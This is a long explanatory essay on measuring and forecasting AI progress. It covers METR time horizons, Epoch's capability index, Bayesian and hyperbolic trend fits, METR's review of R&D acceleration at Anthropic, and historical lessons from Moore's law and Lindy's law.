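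Epoch AI's September update makes a forecast that later models can test in the same way. It extends the reasoning line to January 2027 and gives a 90% prediction interval for the next model to set a record, based on 500 resampled versions of the index and the scatter of past records around the line. For a record set on 3 December 2026, the line predicts 168.8 and the interval runs from 165.2 to 175.0. The interval rises over time, so from 17 September any model that only just beat Claude Fable 5 would have fallen below it. A fair test would need scores from the method Epoch used at the time, which it has since replaced with a Bayesian model.

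### Four paths through METR's data

Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted METR's task results and the trend over time in a single Bayesian model. In the model, each task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, plus a random part for tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length. The random part is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

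Each AI also has an ability score, which follows a shared path over time with random variation. Moss tried four paths. The linear path makes the horizon grow exponentially, and the quadratic path makes it grow superexponentially. The power-law path can curve upward or downward, and the saturating path levels off.

The main analysis uses METR's newer data, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On the linear path, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The power law was superexponential.

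The four paths' Brier scores, the average squared error of the predicted chances of success, were all 0.067. The paths also scored almost the same on a second test, which estimates how well each one predicts observations left out one at a time. This is unsurprising because most of the omitted observations have others on both sides, and a path can predict these well but still be wrong beyond the range of the data.

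The dates in the table are average forecasts, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 80% columns give the task length at which an AI would succeed on 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

| Path of ability | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success | One month, 80% success | 125 years, 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029 – Oct 2031) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033 – Feb 2036) |
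| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | Jun 2029 (May 2028 – Feb 2031) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029 – Mar 2035) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027 – Aug 2030) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029 – Dec 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. On the linear path, each doubling takes 4.3 months, so the total is almost four years. On the quadratic path, the total is 25 months because the doublings keep getting shorter. The choice between these two paths moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by more than two and a half years. Each interval assumes that its path is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which path to use.

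The month here seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, although the horizon counts working time. Counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling gives a horizon of 3.6 hours in December 2025, fairly close to the 4.9 hours METR measured for Opus 4.5. If the threshold were a working month of 167 hours, the same calculation would give 49 minutes. The linear trend would reach a working month about nine months before it reaches a calendar month.

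On that reading, the linear path reaches a 40-hour working week in about March 2027. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra had already reached about that level in the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues, which slightly favours the faster paths. But the lead is only four months, or about one doubling, and it would disappear if the estimated human times in the new suite were double the true times.

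### METR's replies

A METR researcher replied to Moss that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the four paths probably wouldn't fit them. The researcher guessed that the linear path and a slightly superexponential power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four paths to the combined data. The paths still scored about equally well, but models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth path followed closely.

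Moss doubts that such old models help much with forecasting, which is reasonable if the pace did change in 2024. But Moss didn't try a line with a break in it, partly because each run takes a long time, though a related shape did best in Epoch's study. The omission matters for forecasts because a smooth curve has to bend upward to follow a single past speed-up and keeps bending after the data end, while a broken line continues straight at the new pace.

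METR staff also questioned the 80% results. Moss had first said that METR's 80% horizons describe a task of average difficulty for its length. METR replied that its curves use every task of a given length, including hard ones, and Moss accepted the correction. The two sets of estimates still differ widely. For the newest model in one comparison, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about five minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. If METR's figure is more accurate, the linear forecast's dates for 80% success are about 13 months too late.

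### Hyperbolic fits

In August 2025, shortly after METR measured GPT-5, a forecaster proposed that the time horizon was heading for infinity at a fixed date, along the curve

h = C/(T − t)^q.

T is the date of the singularity, and q sets how abruptly the horizon rises. The best-fitting T was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3. With q = 2, the squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential.

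The comparison was unfair in the same way as the one between METR's exponential and Ge and colleagues' logistic curve. The forecaster had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the original scale. When another reader fitted the exponential directly to the horizons, its error fell to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The forecaster acknowledged the mistake and corrected the post.

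The original results already gave a reason to doubt the hyperbola, because it fitted better the more it resembled an exponential. The fit improved as q increased to about 40, while the singularity moved further away. The curve's growth rate is q/(T − t), so when T is distant, the rate hardly changes over the years covered by the data and the curve is almost an exponential.

All three dates have now passed. METR's November results still gave GPT-6 Astra a finite horizon, so those versions of the curve were wrong. Later dates with higher values of q remain possible but are hard to test with METR's data. Moss included a singularity in the Bayesian model and gave it a prior, which is the range of dates considered plausible before seeing the data. Fitting the model barely changed that range, so any singularity date taken from it would mostly reflect the starting assumption.

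*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* agrees that METR's own measure is not yet good evidence for a finite-time singularity. The paper finds more support in its comparison of AIs with people, but that measure is unstable and gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes.

Evidence of superexponential growth wouldn't be enough to establish a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth is speeding up, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure is still finite at every date. A hyperbola, by contrast, reaches infinity at a finite date T. Its growth rate doubles whenever the time left before T halves, so a hyperbola whose growth rate went from 10% to 20% in a month would reach infinity a month later. Moss's quadratic path is like the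 first example. It reaches 125 years of human work as early as December 2029, but it never reaches infinity.

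## Telling faster progress from a change in the measure

METR's reported doubling time has fallen by almost half since its first paper. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. METR later reported about four months for recent models, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months in November 2026. The drop from seven months to 3.6 means that horizons grow tenfold a year instead of a little over threefold.

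These figures aren't directly comparable. The first is an average over six years, including the fast growth of 2024, while the later ones cover only recent models. METR also changed its tasks twice between the first figure and the last. Most of the apparent speed-up comes from the drop from seven months to four, which raises the growth rate by 75%. The drop from four months to 3.6 raises it by only 11%, and choosing a different starting model can easily have a larger effect than that.

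### Start dates and tasks

The first paper already contained a faster estimate, a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone. Kwa and colleagues suggested, based on only six models, that the pace might have risen to one doubling every three to five months.

The start date matters even more because METR's current figures include a flat year, between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when horizons stayed at about four minutes. Horizons doubled 6.9 times from GPT-2's two seconds to that level, and another 7.5 times from there to Claude Opus 4.6's 719 minutes. An analyst looking for a change of pace has to place the flat year either before or after the break.

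| Break placed at | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Apparent speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.1 months | 4.6 months | 1.5× |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 8.8 months | 3.1 months | 2.8× |

A recent trend that starts at the end of the pause includes the recovery but not the pause. The choice of last model matters less here. If the series ends with Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, the doubling times after the break are 5.2 and 3.3 months.

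The task suite also affects the slope. METR found that the tasks driving its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so version 1.1 added longer ones and dropped some that were flawed, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR kept the same method and still publishes both series, so they can be compared directly. GPT-4's horizon went from about five minutes in the first version to about four in the current one, while Opus 4.5's went from 289 minutes to 293. Although the models didn't change, the doubling time between them falls from 5.5 months to 5.2.

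A correction to the curve fitting probably made that difference smaller. METR's software had penalized steep success curves more strongly than intended. According to METR, the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which would have made the trend too steep. Removing it should therefore lengthen the doubling time, so the new tasks probably shortened it by more than the comparison suggests.

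Errors in the recorded human times could also change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler, whose variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short and the true trend is steeper. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, correcting for this would add one doubling to the 14.4 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, which would shorten the long-run doubling time by about 6%. The same correction could shorten the doubling time of a more recent trend, starting at four minutes, by 12%, because that trend contains only 7.5 doublings.

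### What changed in 2024?

Choosing a different start date or task suite changes the size of the bend but doesn't remove it. The simplest explanation is that models really did start improving faster when companies began training them to reason with reinforcement learning. Epoch's comparison of curves fits this explanation, but it also fits others, because much else changed in 2024.

Lewis suspects that the tests cause the apparent acceleration. METR's suite combines several sets of tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps of software work, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), and most of the rest come from a set of longer tasks called HCAST. Raw scores start rising faster at about 25%, where models have solved nearly all the SWAA tasks and begin to solve HCAST tasks. If success rises more sharply with ability on HCAST tasks than on SWAA tasks, a model series that improves at a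 constant rate will appear to speed up at that point.

There is good reason to expect this, because a long task is roughly a chain of short ones, and small gains on each step compound. If a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step task rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 36% to 54%. In logits, a gain of 0.5 per step becomes a gain of 0.8 on the task. Lewis also notes that the trend is steeper when fitted to HCAST alone, and that METR's curves predict too much success on short tasks, as they would if those tasks discriminated less.

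Lewis makes a related argument about the ECI. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Epoch estimates each benchmark's discrimination, so this difference shouldn't distort the index by itself. But if new benchmarks concentrate on what reasoning models do best, the index may have shifted towards those skills just as the models acquired them. Lewis treats WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination and no visible acceleration, as a rough control. It is an imperfect one, because WeirdML would also show no acceleration if Epoch is right that recent training hasn't focused on its conditions.

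In 2024, frontier horizons crossed much of the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. That region explains little of the bend in the trend, because METR's straight-line method barely reflects it. METR's published log horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores almost perfectly, so a bend in the horizons also appears in the scores.

Joel Becker of METR has suggested further possibilities: the test tasks may have come to resemble the tasks companies train on, they may favour AIs over people, or the bend may be chance. Chance was a reasonable explanation in early 2025. The standard error of a fitted slope is

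σ/√Σ(t − t̄)²,

where σ is the typical scatter of the points around the line, t is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. With six models spread evenly over a year and a scatter of half a doubling, the error is 0.6 doublings a year. The rate for 2024 was only 0.8 doublings a year above the long-run average, or 1.3 standard errors. With twelve models over two years, the error falls to 0.23, and a four-month doubling time is more than five standard errors above a seven-month one. Choosing the break after seeing the data makes a chance bend more likely than these figures imply, but probably not by enough to rescue the explanation.

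### Evidence that could separate the explanations

One useful test is whether all companies sped up together. A join between tests should affect every company's models when they reach the same score, while a new training method should affect each company when it adopts the method. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, breaks the ECI frontier down by company. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025.

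Anthropic's models were reaching similar scores without improving faster, which counts against an explanation based only on a join between tests. It counts less against Lewis's other argument, because if the new benchmarks reward reasoning in particular, a company that started training for reasoning later would also appear to accelerate later. As nostalgebraist acknowledges, the data for single companies are also sparse.

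Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December 2026, a month after OpenAI published its own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. If loss kept falling at its old rate while capability scores began rising faster, the cause was probably not bigger pretraining runs or better pretraining methods. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the cause was reinforcement learning or a flaw in the tests, because neither would affect the loss.

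The loss curve can still help in comparing individual models. A commenter replying to Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, interprets Kaplan's chart as confirming that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. If so, any difference in capability between them arose after pretraining.

One could test for Lewis's join by fitting the trend within HCAST alone and looking for a bend there. But the models from before the bend scored below about 25% on the whole suite, so they passed few HCAST tasks, and their results would give little evidence about the earlier pace. A better test would be to run old and new models on several new sets of tasks, each covering the whole range of difficulty.

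Researchers can check whether the tasks favour AIs by comparing them with ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, did this using figures on internal work from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at 3.6 months each. It would lower the line by that amount without changing its slope, so it wouldn't explain a bend. The bend would be suspect only if the factor had grown.

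Naam reports that it is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. This is evidence that recent trends on test tasks overstate progress on real work. It is weaker evidence about 2024, because the internal figures don't go back that far and Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from another index rather than measured by METR.

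METR's November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that progress has been uneven, but they are a first measurement, and the same tasks would have to be repeated on later models to show how quickly judgement is improving.

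### Jumps and release dates

Even a perfect measure can make a one-off improvement look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index rises by s points a year, with a single jump of J points halfway through a period of T years. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points in that period has a slope of about

s + 1.5·J/T.

If the true pace s is 15 points a year, a jump of 9.3 points in the middle of one year gives a fitted slope of 29 for that year, nearly double the true pace before and after the jump. If progress then continues at 15 points a year for another year, the slope fitted over both years is about 20. If the pace had really doubled, the slope would stay at about 29. The quickest way to tell a jump from faster progress is to look only at models released after the jump, but there are usually very few of these when people start arguing about whether progress has sped up.

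Release dates can have a similar effect. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart, and the second scores 15 points higher. If the company holds back the first for four months and releases the second immediately, they appear eight months apart on the chart, and the slope between them is 22.5 points a year instead of 15, even though the pace of research hasn't changed.

The same problem can produce a false slowdown. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, up from 92 for o3 in April. At that rate, the horizon would double in about 197 days, close to the old seven-month pace, so the faster growth of 2024 seemed to have faded. The 80% horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. One reply to tdo called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. That curve reached four hours at 80%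 success by the end of 2025, and the commenter expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year.

The commenter was right about the curve. In November, the 80% horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 were still only 32 and 27 minutes. But GPT-5 was not a sign that the general trend was slowing. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so the next doubling took about 101 days. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The ECI showed even less of a slowdown. A straight line through the reasoning models' records up to GPT-5 missed the records of the following six months by 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress.

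The mistake was to read a trend from two or three releases. It would also be a mistake to extrapolate from the fast interval that followed, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which taken alone implies a doubling time of less than two months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These problems all arise in METR's attempt to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3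 or 3 times the earlier pace.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That description omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and replaces METR's baseline, the average pace over about nineteen months ending in October 2025, with the pace at one point a year earlier.

The public evidence for the estimate is a chart of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows METR's results alongside two replots of this chart by a LessWrong user, who tried other lines and other selections of models (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

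| Analysis | New pace relative to old |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main fit | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's range across analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63× |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69× |

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. The choice of analysis matters more at the low end, where it can reduce the estimate to almost no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure it gets with all developers' models: the index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index understated the earlier scores, part of the doubling would be an error in the starting points. If Anthropic tunes less to benchmarks, the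 index may be a poor guide to how it compares with other companies, but its own acceleration could still be real.

The case for a jump rests on Mythos, a class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that view much harder to defend, because they continue to rise steeply after the jump. Adding them also raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a steeper slope fits quite well.

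The ratios of 1.63 and 1.9 aren't directly comparable, because dprkay measures the change from the pace before Mythos, while METR measures it from the pace before October 2025. If Anthropic had already sped up before Mythos, dprkay's baseline includes some of the faster progress, which lowers the ratio. dprkay thinks the pace has now roughly doubled, but was more like 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

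The trend also depends on which models are plotted. In another replot, which leaves out the Mythos and most of the Sonnet models, the recent Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos models. Both trends can't continue for long, or the Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's outputs. If so, a trend fitted to the Opus models alone would overstate the company's underlying pace, because the catch-up is temporary.

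Unreleased models help distinguish a jump from a slope, but they can also introduce a dating error. If a chart dates public models by their release and unreleased ones by when Anthropic first tested them, the newest points sit too far to the left and the line becomes too steep. The error may be small here. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public models on METR's chart, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. They differ from the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

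METR saw much more than the chart, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can redraw the AECI trend but can't check the main basis for METR's confidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not end the disagreement.

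The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for roughly four fifths of the present speed-up, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation: the speed-up from reasoning training that OpenAI's models showed in 2024 may have reached Anthropic a year later. On that account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

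If a late gain from reasoning training explains the speed-up, Anthropic's trend line should be steeper but still straight, and it may flatten once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the training compute that its share can't double again. If AI assistance explains it, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other companies that use similar assistants should speed up too. Forecasts that compound the measured speed-up depend heavily on which explanation is right.

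The first new data point is an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, mentioned in Kaplan's December article. Lifland compares it with Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, at 179.4. The 6.9-point gap is about as large as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to one reply, a model that kept up the pace between those two would have reached 185 by mid-November, so 186.3 in early December is roughly on trend. That supports a continued fast pace, but both a straight line at the new slope and a curve just starting to bend upward would pass close to the point.

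## Arguing from straight lines on graphs

Many forecasts of AI progress rest on a short argument:

1. Some measure has followed a straight line on a given axis for years.
2. Nobody knows of a cause that will bend the line soon.
3. The line will therefore probably continue for a while.

The argument doesn't depend on a theory of why the line is straight, which makes it easy to apply and hard to evaluate. Critics may object that the analyst chose the axis and the measure, or claim to know which input to the trend will run out. Critics who accept both premises may still ask how long "a while" is.

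### From Moore's law to AI

The most famous example is from Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel. In 1965 he plotted the number of components on the most complex chips against time, with a log vertical axis. The count had doubled every year, from a single transistor in 1959 to 50 or 60 components. He extended the line by ten years, which gave about 65,000 (2^16) components in 1975. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that he had not expected much precision, but the chips of the next decade fell fairly close to the line.

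The blogger Scott Alexander nicknamed straight-line trends the "Gods of Straight Lines" in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018). He argued that people who say an exponential can't continue have a very bad record. For example, a futurist in 1970 would have wrongly scoffed at the idea of a million transistors on one chip within 20 years. He also named some trends that did break, including Moore's law, which seemed to be slowing by 2018.

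Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to AI in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that models could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and that expecting this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". The lines showed two inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Each was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute, their product, was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by nearly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. It had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so Aschenbrenner expected another jump in capability of about the same size.

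The weak step in the argument is from compute to ability. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and inferred that a similar increase in compute would lead to something like an expert. But no measurement shows that the distance from high-school student to researcher equals the distance from preschooler to high-school student. In an addendum, Aschenbrenner himself predicts that progress will become several times slower after the early 2030s, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending and will have used up the one-time gains from specialised chips.

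In the 2026 essay *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker defends straight-line trends by arguing that most people start out suspicious of them, then notice that the trends keep predicting the future better than their own implicit guesses. Becker concedes that the essay illustrates this intuition more than it provides evidence for it, though the intuition may well be right. A proper comparison would need guesses and trend lines that people had written down in advance. Becker also suggests, as a starting point rather than a literal truth, that AI skills at very different levels improve at similar rates. Naam's figures show OpenAI's internal horizon rising much more slowly than benchmark trends implied, which is evidence against this suggestion.

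### Why a line might stay straight

One explanation for the straight lines is that the inputs grow exponentially. Alexander's 2018 post discusses a study by four economists, which found that transistor density kept growing at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold after 1971. Each researcher therefore achieved less. Alexander considers this pattern normal. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year.

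Growth in compute can produce steady gains in AI in the same way, but compute is growing much faster than the number of researchers behind Moore's law did. An 18-fold rise in researchers between 1971 and 2018 is a little over 6% a year. Training compute that quadruples every year grows 18-fold in about two years. An industry can add 6% more researchers a year for decades, but it can't quadruple its compute every year for that long, so the record of Moore's law is weak evidence of how long AI's trends will last.

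Another explanation is that new techniques keep arriving, as with stacked sigmoids. Alexander's follow-up, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The list makes it plausible that another technique will arrive, but not that it will arrive in time to continue the trend.

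A third possibility is that an industry treats the line as a target. Mollick (2006) describes how chip companies based their production goals on Moore's law, which helped make it true, although Mollick thinks the law's reputation exceeds its performance. Something similar may be happening in AI, where, according to Becker, belief in straight lines influences the major companies' goals. A target keeps a line straight only while companies can afford to meet it. Moore noted that a typical piece of chip-making equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Had the chip industry's revenue stayed on trend, that revenue would have made up a tenth of the world economy by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. Moore concluded that this growth had to slow.

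Moore's 1975 forecast shows how looking at the causes of a trend can improve a forecast. Moore divided the growth in components per chip into three parts: larger chips, finer features and "cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less space. The densest memory chip of the time had no space left to save, so Moore predicted that the count would soon double every two years instead of every year. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies the count by 32 instead of about 1,000.

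But Moore pushed his predicted change in slope back five years, because Intel was developing two denser memory chips that would have kept the component count on the old line. Neither reached the market as a memory chip, because stray particles from the packaging corrupted the stored data. The slope changed immediately, as Moore had originally calculated it should. His breakdown of the trend into causes predicted the change better than extending the straight line did, and better than his inside knowledge of Intel's next two products.

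### Choosing the graph that gives a line

Moore joked in 1995 that "Moore's law" had come to mean almost anything about semiconductors that "when plotted on semi-log paper approximates a straight line". Semi-log paper has one logarithmic axis and one linear axis. If people try many measures and keep the ones that look straight, the straight lines are partly a result of that selection.

Aschenbrenner comes close to recommending a search for axes that make a curve straight. He writes in a footnote that benchmark scores improve consistently with scale, and that seeing this is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph". He means this as reassurance that the trends hold for useful skills as well as for training loss. But some choice of axis will straighten any smooth, steadily rising curve, so finding one is weak evidence that the line will continue.

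People can also choose the measure in hindsight. Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down* (2018) suggests that we track computations per second per dollar because transistors succeeded, and would define progress in computing differently if nobody had invented them. The measure used for Moore's law has also changed. Semiconductor Digest points out that Moore counted resistors and capacitors as well as transistors, and that the later switch to counting only transistors breaks the original line.

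The best way to test a straight-line trend is to look only at points that appeared after someone had chosen the axis and the measure. METR's chart does fairly well on this test. Kwa and colleagues chose a log axis for time horizons in March 2025, and horizons have since grown at least exponentially. But they have grown faster than the line in the original paper, so the later points support the log axis better than they support the slope.

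### Forecasts that levelled off too soon

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) responds to the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees, but argues that this doesn't show when the bend will come. The essay ranks three forecasts that put the bend too early, with Ge and colleagues' fitted plateau in first place.

The second example is solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (which the essay misattributes to a "World Energy Organization") showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing. The third example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so the decline has to slow at some point, but the UN repeatedly projected that it would slow almost immediately. The decline may finally have slowed in South Korea in 2025,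 while Colombia's and Chile's rates were still falling.

Solar power only partly supports extrapolating straight lines, because its growth did slow, though much later and more gently than the International Energy Agency expected. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) extended solar's growth of 42.5% a year and found that solar would provide 20% of the world's energy in 2027. For comparison, they cited an optimistic scenario from the agency in which solar panels produced 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar was already producing about 7% of the world's electricity by 2024, so the agency's scenario looks much too slow. But electricity accounts for only about 40% of primary energy use, so solar's share of the total was about 3%, less than half of what the straight line required by then.

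Alexander's own example of a trend that levelled off is the air speed record. It rose through several generations of engine until 1976 and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since. The engines of the time were near their limit, and no country wanted to pay for the next kind. Alexander thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this.

Alexander chose the three embarrassing forecasts because they had failed, so they don't show how often predictions of a plateau fail. Examples of trends that didn't continue are also easy to find. Farmer and Lafond note that the growth of wind power slowed sharply in about 1988, and that a forecast for nuclear power made in 1980 from production figures alone would have been far too optimistic.

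### Lindy's law and the 22%

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, under which the trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has, because an observer is unlikely to arrive just before the end. For example, if a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

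Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that the trend would end within another two years. The figure comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least s more years is

(a/(a + s))^k.

With k = 1, the chance of surviving two more years is 7/9, so the chance of ending within that time is 22%. The arithmetic is correct, but the essay describes the rule inconsistently. In one place a process lasts as long again "on average", and in another this is the median. The 22% follows from the median version, in which the average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. For the average to be seven years, k has to be 2, which lowers the median to 2.9 years and raises the chance of ending within two years to 40%.

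The start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Ends within two years, k = 1 | Ends within two years, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| Alexander's choice (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| First reasoning model (September 2024) | 20 months | 55% | 79% |

Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI. The essay's instruction to count from the last time the trend changed shape favours the last row. If AI progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch's comparison of curves suggests, the count should start then.

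A trend can also end by speeding up, as it did in 2024, so the 22% is the chance that the trend changes in some way. The chance of a plateau is lower, and people who cite 22% as the probability that AI stalls are misreading it.

Another objection is that the rule assumes a trend is observed at a random moment, but people notice a boom while it is under way, when it may be close to its peak. In 1976, 73 years after the first powered flight, the rule would have given the air speed record even odds of another 73 years of progress and a 1.4% chance that progress would stop within a year.

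Alexander offers Lindy's law only as a fallback and agrees that understanding the process is better. He mainly asks that anyone who says AI will never reach some dangerous level either present a model of the causes or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That is reasonable to ask of someone who predicts a plateau. The argument gives much less support to someone who extends the line to 2035, because even on Alexander's numbers the trend has only a 50% chance of lasting until 2033.

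### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation systematically. They collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each possible past year, they calculated the average yearly change in log cost over the previous five years and extended that trend from that year's cost, up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

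They treat progress as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. With m yearly changes to estimate the slope, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from getting the slope wrong, which matters more the further the line extends. The table shows the typical errors in log cost given by the formula, as multiples of the error one year ahead.

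| Years ahead | Slope from 5 yearly changes | Slope from 16 yearly changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

The real errors grew at close to this rate, but they were larger overall than the simplest version of the model implied, because a surprise in one year tended to continue into the next. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, which let them give realistic ranges for their forecasts. They predicted that solar panel prices would most likely keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

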